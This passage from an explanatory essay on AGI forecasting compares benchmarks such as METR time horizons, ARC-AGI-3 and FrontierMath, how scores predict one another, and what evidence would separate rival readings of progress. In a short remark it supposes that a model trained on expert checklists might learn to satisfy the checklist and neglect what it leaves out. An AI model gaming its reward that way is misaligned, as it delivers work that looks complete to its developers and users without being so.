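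METR found similar exponential growth in several fields, which supports the idea of a delay, but the delay could be long. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold difference is ten doublings, or about three and a half years at METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days. Under LEAP's definition, a single occupation that far behind would delay AGI by the same amount.

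Feedback is also scarce partly because it is expensive to produce. AA-Briefcase turns messy office work into checklists, and a developer could use similar checklists as rewards in training. But experts spent months writing the tasks, and a model trained this way might learn to satisfy the checklist and neglect whatever it leaves out. If forgetting causes many of the failures in long projects, better memory could close much of the gap quickly, even if feedback remains scarce.

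### Whether the gap is closing

AI is clearly getting better at messy work. Wiblin says it has gone "from catastrophic failure to mere failure". He also says that no existing evaluation can show whether AI is improving faster or slower on messy work than on tidy work, and the scores support this.

Some comparisons over time are misleading because the scores come from different tests. The best agent completed 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects in October 2025, and Fable 5 fully completed 3% of AA-Briefcase tasks in June 2026. The two tests have different tasks and scoring, so the similar results don't mean that agents barely improved in those eight months.

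Even with an unchanged test, whether the gap between tidy and messy tasks is shrinking can depend on the scale used to measure it. OpenAI's success rates of 79% and 25% are 54 percentage points apart. If they rose to 90% and 45%, the gap would shrink to 45 points but stay at 2.4 in log-odds. Once the success rate on tidy tasks nears 100%, the gap in percentage points also has to shrink as the rate on messy tasks improves, however slowly.

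OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks offer one of the few chances to compare rates of progress. The rise from 23% to 46% is an increase of 1.05 in log-odds. On METR's curve, dividing this increase by the slope β gives the growth in the logarithm of the time horizon. The horizon therefore grew 5.7-fold in seven months if the slope is 0.6, doubling every 2.8 months, or threefold if the slope is 0.95, doubling every 4.4 months. METR's latest doubling time for tidy tasks, 3.6 months, falls between these, so on this calculation the gap stayed about the same, as the delay view predicts.

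The calculation assumes that METR's slopes apply to OpenAI's work and that researchers gave their agents similar tasks in March and October. The researchers may have delegated harder tasks as the agents improved, or learned which tasks not to delegate. Naam's comparison, in which OpenAI's internal horizon fell further behind METR's extrapolated trend, leads to the opposite conclusion. Both comparisons cover a few months of AI research at one company. Outside software and research, the repeated measurements are mostly in dollars or Elo points, and nobody has a reliable way to convert these into the units used in the tidy tests.

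## What the cases share and which observations would separate the readings

Each of the eight cases uses a different unit, defines a full score differently, and leaves something out of its measure. Bank balances and Elo points are extreme examples of this problem. The table compares the measures on the properties that matter most to a forecaster.

| Case | Top of the scale | How parts combine | Human baseline | Effect of harness | Exposure to training data | Room left | Link to outcomes outside |
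|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI score | A well-educated adult's abilities | Average with thresholds | For some parts, no human total | Large for memory | Graders check for memorisation | 43 points for GPT-5 | Untested |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Every game finished in few moves | Weighted average, slow play costs a lot | About 48% on public games | 37 points for Astra | Secret games, but practice on similar ones is possible | Almost none with an adapter | None shown |
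| FrontierMath | Every final answer correct | Share solved | Experts' view of difficulty | Some | OpenAI holds most problems | About 6 points | Open problems in mathematics |
| METR time horizon | None | Fitted curve | Time a skilled newcomer needs | Unclear | About 15% of older tasks are public | Little on older tasks | Disputed |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | None | One fitted ability | None | Depends on each benchmark | Depends on each benchmark | Epoch AI adds new benchmarks | Rises with revenue and time horizon |
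| AI Futures Model | Automated coder, then AGI | Weighted mix of three methods | A company's own engineers | Depends on its inputs | Depends on its inputs | Targets not reached | Missed the speed-up of November 2026 |
| Metaculus questions | Four passes by one system | Every part required | Human judges, students' results | Only a unified system counts | Possible for the exams | Judges, a game and a robot task | None shown |
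| Professional work | Ranges from a grader's preference to a profit | Ranges from averages to all-or-nothing | Good in some tests, missing in others | Large where memory matters | Unclear | Large on whole projects | Direct for the shop and café |

The harness changed a conclusion most clearly on ARC-AGI-3, where whether Astra's score was partial depended on the harness used. On FrontierMath, the meaning of a full score mattered more than the harness. Epoch AI had estimated that about a fifth of the problems were beyond current models, but all of those problems could be faulty.

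The rule for combining parts affected the conclusion in three cases. GPT-5 scores 57% or 24% on the same list of abilities, depending on the type of average. Claude Fable 5 usually beat experts on single tasks but rarely met every requirement of a messier one. On the Metaculus questions, better exam results barely change the forecast date, because the exams are no longer what delays it.

A missing or unrealistic human baseline made AI look further behind than it may be. ARC Prize sets the human score at 100%, about twice what its average tester scored on the public games. Vending-Bench 2 uses $63,000 for comparison, an amount no person has earned on it.

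Prior exposure to benchmark problems mattered less than people often assume. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath brought no clear advantage, and removing METR's public tasks hardly changed most models' time horizons. Practice on similar puzzles probably raised scores more, at least on ARC-AGI-2, and keeping test problems secret can't prevent such practice.

### Why sound steps may not make a sound chain

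A forecaster needs several steps to get from any of these scores to a date for AGI. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) shows that each step can be well supported while the conclusion is not. The paper is about projectibility, which is whether evidence about observed cases justifies a particular claim about unobserved ones.

The idea comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who noted that the same observations always fit rival generalisations. Suppose an AI passes tests in law, mathematics and coding. It may have general ability, or it may only be good at short tasks that supply all the necessary information. Both descriptions fit these results, and another short, self-contained test, say in medicine, wouldn't distinguish them. A forecaster has to change the condition that might matter, for example by making the tasks longer or withholding some of the information.

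Reynolds describes each piece of evidence by its system, cases, conditions, measured outcome and period. Two steps connect if all five are the same at the end of the first step and the start of the second, or if separate evidence links the two. Even then, the conclusion can fail because something that affects the second step may vary with the first, or because the two steps may share data, so that one error damages both.

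An invented example based on one of his shows how the steps of an argument can connect and still lead to a wrong conclusion. For every 100 legal memos each writes, an AI with a low benchmark score produces 40 faulty ones and an AI with a high score produces 10. Lawyers catch 45 of these 50 faulty memos, or 90%. At that rate, four faulty memos from the weaker AI and one from the stronger would get past them. But the weaker AI mostly invents citations, which are easy to spot, and the lawyers catch 39 of its 40 faulty memos. The stronger AI mostly leaves out relevant cases, and they catch only six of its 10. So one faulty memo from the weaker AI and four from the stronger get through, the reverse of the prediction.

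A forecast based on METR's time horizon might run like this:

1. GPT-6 Astra finishes about half of METR's week-long tasks, so it will finish about half of new tasks of the same kind.
2. An AI that can do this will also finish much of the work that researchers at AI companies delegate.
3. As AI finishes more of that work, AI research speeds up.
4. Faster research brings AGI by 2028.

There is some evidence for every step, but it doesn't join up well:

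| Join | What the evidence covers | What the next step needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Self-contained tasks scored by a program | Work on large existing systems, judged by staff |
| 2 to 3 | Tasks delegated at OpenAI | The pace of research at Anthropic |
| 3 to 4 | A doubled pace with people still in charge | Research without people, and skill at nearly all cognitive work |

The first link is weak because project maintainers would have rejected at least half of the AI-written changes that passed an automatic test. Tadepalli's argument affects the third link, because extra computing power for experiments may explain part of the faster pace. The steps also share METR as a source. It produced both the time horizons and the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, and the AI Futures Project uses both.

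Multiplying the chances of the four steps gives the right overall chance only if each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded in the form the next step needs. In the memo example, the 90% was accurate, but the prediction still failed.

Reynolds doesn't require a perfect match at every join, which would rule out all forecasts. But his standard is still stricter than a forecaster needs, because he is asking what the evidence justifies, while a forecaster wants a probability. A weak join is a reason to widen the range of dates for AGI, but not by itself a reason to expect AGI later.

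Direct evidence can sometimes replace part of the inference from benchmark scores to general intelligence. Once AI had solved famous open problems, nobody needed FrontierMath to predict whether it could. No such evidence exists yet for AGI, so forecasters have to test whether each step in the inference follows from the one before.

Published totals often hide changes on individual questions. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the typical score moved by less than one percentage point, but the typical change on individual questions was nearly seven points, because gains and losses cancelled out in the total. A forecaster who saw only the totals would have concluded that the extra text made almost no difference.

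### Predicting results on unseen tasks

Researchers have studied the link between one test and the next more than the other links. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe, a method that rates each question on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, attention and subject knowledge. A language model assigns the ratings, from 0 to 5 or more, using written rules. An AI's results on 16,108 rated questions then give its level on each scale, which is roughly the demand at which it succeeds half the time.

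Suppose an AI has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The AI will probably fail, because its second ability is too low. This makes the missing-ability reading testable, since anyone who holds it can name the ability's scale and predict which questions an AI will fail.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each of 15 AI models to predict that model's results from the ratings and a measure of how easy each answer is to guess. They report the AUROC, which is how often the program gives a randomly chosen solved question a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

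| Questions to predict | Average of 15 models | GPT-4o | OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training the predictor | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

*ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the version published in *Nature* in 2026, reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. That number appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, which isn't the share of predictions that were correct. Even a true accuracy of 88% would be only a small improvement for o1, which solved 84% of the questions, because a program that always predicted success would be right 84% of the time.

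The results count against an extreme narrow-skill reading. If a score showed nothing beyond skill at one format, general demands wouldn't help predict results on a new benchmark, and they clearly do. But the predictions got worse mainly for reasoning models, which matter most for current forecasts. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions and gaps in the range of demands that their questions cover. These data also can't rule out that reasoning models' skills depend more on what developers trained them for.

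Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) presents the study as resolving the debate about whether AI can reason. Tests of "reasoning" differ so much in difficulty that the same model can score above 90% on one and below 15% on another, which explains many of the conflicting claims. These differences don't show whether AI will keep rising through the levels of difficulty, which is what forecasters disagree about.

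Other researchers predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score, and they estimated the rest by assuming that two hidden numbers per model explain most of the pattern. When they hid known scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 points. They also predicted scores for 27 newly released models, using five known scores per model and data from earlier models, with a median error of 4.8 points. Changing the harness alone can move a score by more than five points, so there is little room to make these predictions more accurate.

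One of the two numbers tracks general capability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it. The other separates subjects, with coding and long documents at one end and web search and contest mathematics at the other. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also report that two factors explain over 90% of the differences between models, but that figure comes from small blocks of data with no missing scores, such as six models on 13 benchmarks. Six models can differ in at most five independent ways, so two factors were bound to explain a good deal.

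The pattern may not last either. Reynolds cites Krakauer's preliminary analysis of four benchmarks, in which one factor explained 92% of the variation in 2023 and 2024 but only 64% after reasoning models arrived.

Two further studies found that limited testing can predict a model's performance on other tests. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) gave a model only 16 questions and predicted its scores on 112 held-out tasks with an average error below 7% (*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*). *Beyond Scores* (2026) used ability estimates from one mathematics benchmark to predict answers on another, with an average AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86.

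A forecaster learns little from most new benchmark scores, because five of a model's scores are usually enough to guess the sixth. The exceptions deserve more attention, and a median prediction error doesn't show them. Astra's large gain on ARC-AGI-3 was an exception because its general index rose by only four points.

### What each reading predicts

All three readings fit a rising score, so that alone can't decide between them. They differ more on these six observations:

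| Observation | Progress reading | Missing-ability reading | Narrow-skill reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scores on a suite built after the model's training | About as high as on older suites of similar difficulty | Near zero where the suite needs the ability | Low, then rising fast once developers train for it |
| Time until a new suite saturates | Short for most suites | Long, then suddenly short after a new method | Short only where a computer can check answers |
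| Tidy and messy versions of one task | Messy version follows after a steady delay | Gap wherever the messy version needs the ability | Large gap that lasts or grows |
| Gains in areas developers didn't train | Broad | Broad, except for the ability | Small |
| Results at a fixed budget and harness | Most of the improvement remains | Unsolved tasks stay unsolved | Improvement shrinks without specialised help |
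| Earnings and discoveries | Spread across many kinds of work | Stop at work that needs the ability | Concentrated in checkable work |

Test makers often choose tasks that AI has already failed, as with Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath's Erdős problems, so low first scores partly reflect how the tasks were chosen. ARC-AGI-3 is a better example because ARC Prize chose the games by whether people could finish them. Its first scores, around 0.5%, favoured the missing-ability and narrow-skill readings, but the rapid rise that followed removed much of the support for the missing-ability reading. ARC-AGI-4 should provide new first scores in 2027, which would be more useful if supporters of each reading published their predictions beforehand.

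Akhtar and colleagues found that suites curated by experts take longer to saturate, while multiple-choice and other closed formats make little difference. If the narrow-skill reading is right, suites with easily checked answers might saturate sooner, so the finding about formats is slight evidence against that reading. However, the suites also differed in age, which affects saturation. A better comparison would use suites of the same age and difficulty, with half of them in fields where developers train heavily.

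No published test seems to compare tidy and messy versions of the same task, though one could be fairly cheap to run. A tester could take an office task from AA-Briefcase and give the model only the five relevant files and a full list of requirements in some runs, and the whole archive and a vague request in others. Both versions would require the same report, so any difference in results would come from the mess. Repeating this with each new model would show whether the gap between tidy and messy tasks is closing, which Wiblin considers one of the most important open questions about when AI will have a large effect on society.

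Gains in untrained areas are even harder to study from outside. Wiblin says that nearly four years after the release of ChatGPT, the public knows very little about how far training on checkable tasks improves a model's performance on other tasks. Developers could find out by giving one copy of a model extra training on code and mathematics and comparing it with a copy that lacks this training at, say, running a small business. They may have done so, but Wiblin knows of no published results.

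Fixed conditions are easier to arrange, and both ARC Prize's standard harness and WeirdML provide them. Models have improved a great deal on both, although only the ARC-AGI-3 scores jumped.

In January 2026, Wiblin argued that more than half of the gains of 2025 might have come from letting models think for longer, which would make further progress increasingly expensive. He had largely withdrawn this claim by July, after an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that AI still cost about 3% as much as human labour on METR's tasks as the tasks got longer. Models were thinking far longer mainly because their tasks were bigger. This supports the progress reading, but only for the kind of technical work METR tests.

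Evidence from outside the benchmarks is plentiful but uneven. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, as Wiblin says, which refutes the claim that it is a toy, but all three readings are consistent with a useful product. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 are also consistent with the narrow-skill reading, because proofs can be checked. A comparable run of discoveries in a field where feedback takes months would be much harder to explain as narrow skill.

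### A likelihood ratio with invented numbers

Suppose a forecaster gives the progress reading a 40% chance of being right and each of the other two 30%. She puts the probability of AGI by 2032 at 70% if the progress reading is right, 30% if current methods lack an ability, and 10% if scores show only narrow skill. Her overall probability is 0.4 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% = 40%.

A new model then scores above 90% on a familiar coding suite. She had given this result a 95% probability under every reading. The likelihood ratio between any two readings is therefore 0.95/0.95 = 1, and her probabilities for the readings stay the same.

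Next, a developer publishes the training experiment described above, and extra training on code and mathematics also improved the model's office work by at least half as much. She had given this result a 60% chance under the progress reading, 30% under the missing-ability reading and 10% under the narrow-skill reading, so it favours the progress reading over the narrow-skill reading by six to one.

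To update, she multiplies each prior by the matching probability, which gives 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. These add up to 0.36, and dividing each by that total gives her new beliefs:

| | Before | After the expected coding score | If office work improves that much | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress reading | 40% | 40% | 67% | 25% |
| Missing-ability reading | 30% | 30% | 25% | 33% |
| Narrow-skill reading | 30% | 30% | 8% | 42% |
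| AGI by 2032 | 40% | 40% | 55% | 32% |

The experiment is worth running because either result would change her mind, though she can't know in advance which way. The two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances of 36% and 64%, average to the 40% she started with. If she expected the experiment to raise her forecast on balance, she should have raised it before seeing the result.

Counting related results as separate evidence overstates the case, and it is an easy mistake to make. If ten benchmark scores each favoured the progress reading by 1.5 to one and were independent, together they would favour it by about 58 to one. If all ten rose because of the same general improvement, the combined ratio might be little more than 1.5 to one. It is probably much closer to the lower figure, since five scores predict most of the others.

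A result that doesn't separate the readings can still change someone's forecast of when AGI will arrive. Few people on any side expected FrontierMath scores above 90% in 2026. Anyone who had thought such scores more likely that year if AGI was near should have moved their forecast earlier, even if they remained just as unsure which reading was right.

Some sceptics say that even a famous trend should not change anyone's views. A comment on the forum post *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* quotes one of them, Witkin, on METR's graph: "the proper update is zero". That implies a likelihood ratio of exactly one. A ratio close to one is easier to defend, but exactly one is as hard to defend here as it was for ARC-AGI-2, because few sceptics would have ignored the graph if the time horizon had stayed at ten minutes.

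### What forecasters say would change their minds

Forecasters on both sides have named some of the evidence they would accept:

| Forecaster | Evidence | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wiblin | AI-run shops make a profit in competition with human managers | The shop was losing money in September, and the café still had no profit in November |
| Wiblin | Sudden, original insights in an AI's reasoning | No public count |
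| Wiblin | Another speed-up at Anthropic | METR reported one in November |
| Marcus | AI completes tasks from his bet with Brundage | None that he knew of in September |
| Kokotajlo | Events run ahead of or behind *AI 2027* | About 70–90% of the scenario's pace in August |
| Halstead | Growth in coding speed-up slows as AI's judgement or alignment falls behind | Nobody measures this directly |

Wiblin's view falls between the camps. In July he found full automation of AI research plausible in 2028 but still saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s. He cares about sudden insights because developers don't directly reward them, so their appearance would suggest a deeper understanding that might carry over to other fields. A proof alone wouldn't show sudden insight, since an AI can find one by working through known techniques, as most human mathematicians do. To show how their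 models made a discovery, developers would have to publish the reasoning behind it or let outsiders study it.

Kokotajlo, at the early end of the forecasts, checks his dates against *AI 2027*, which can show that they are too early or too late. However, his group also chooses which predictions to grade and how. Lifland and colleagues' biggest miss was their prediction about public interest in AI, and they now doubt their choice of survey for measuring it.

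His co-author Halstead came to expect automated coding sooner after early results from P-Zero Research suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing promising research directions, at least on checkable tasks. But he thinks unreliable judgement or poor alignment could eventually limit how much AI helps, even as its technical skill grows. He also considered the group's model too confident, and lowered its estimated chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

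Marcus, who expects AGI later, has the clearest test, because a bet on specific tasks is hard to reinterpret. But like any all-or-nothing test, it may give no signal for years and then several at once.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works for the US government, wrote in a personal capacity in March 2026, "We no longer have strong quantitative indicators that transformative AI isn't coming soon". Low scores on hard tests used to be such indicators, but most of those low scores are gone. This makes it harder to rule out that transformative AI will arrive soon, but it is only weak evidence that it will.

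People who read the scores the same way could still expect superintelligence at different dates. Wiblin lists four questions that divide people who expect it around 2028 from those who expect it 15 or more years later. Two are close to the dispute over the readings: whether current models lack a crucial ability, and how far training on checkable tasks improves everything else. The other two are how many skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without people, and how much faster research would then go. No benchmark suite in these eight cases measures that speedup. A company that replaced all its researchers with AI might only double its pace if a shortage of chips limited experiments, or it might go 20 times as fast.
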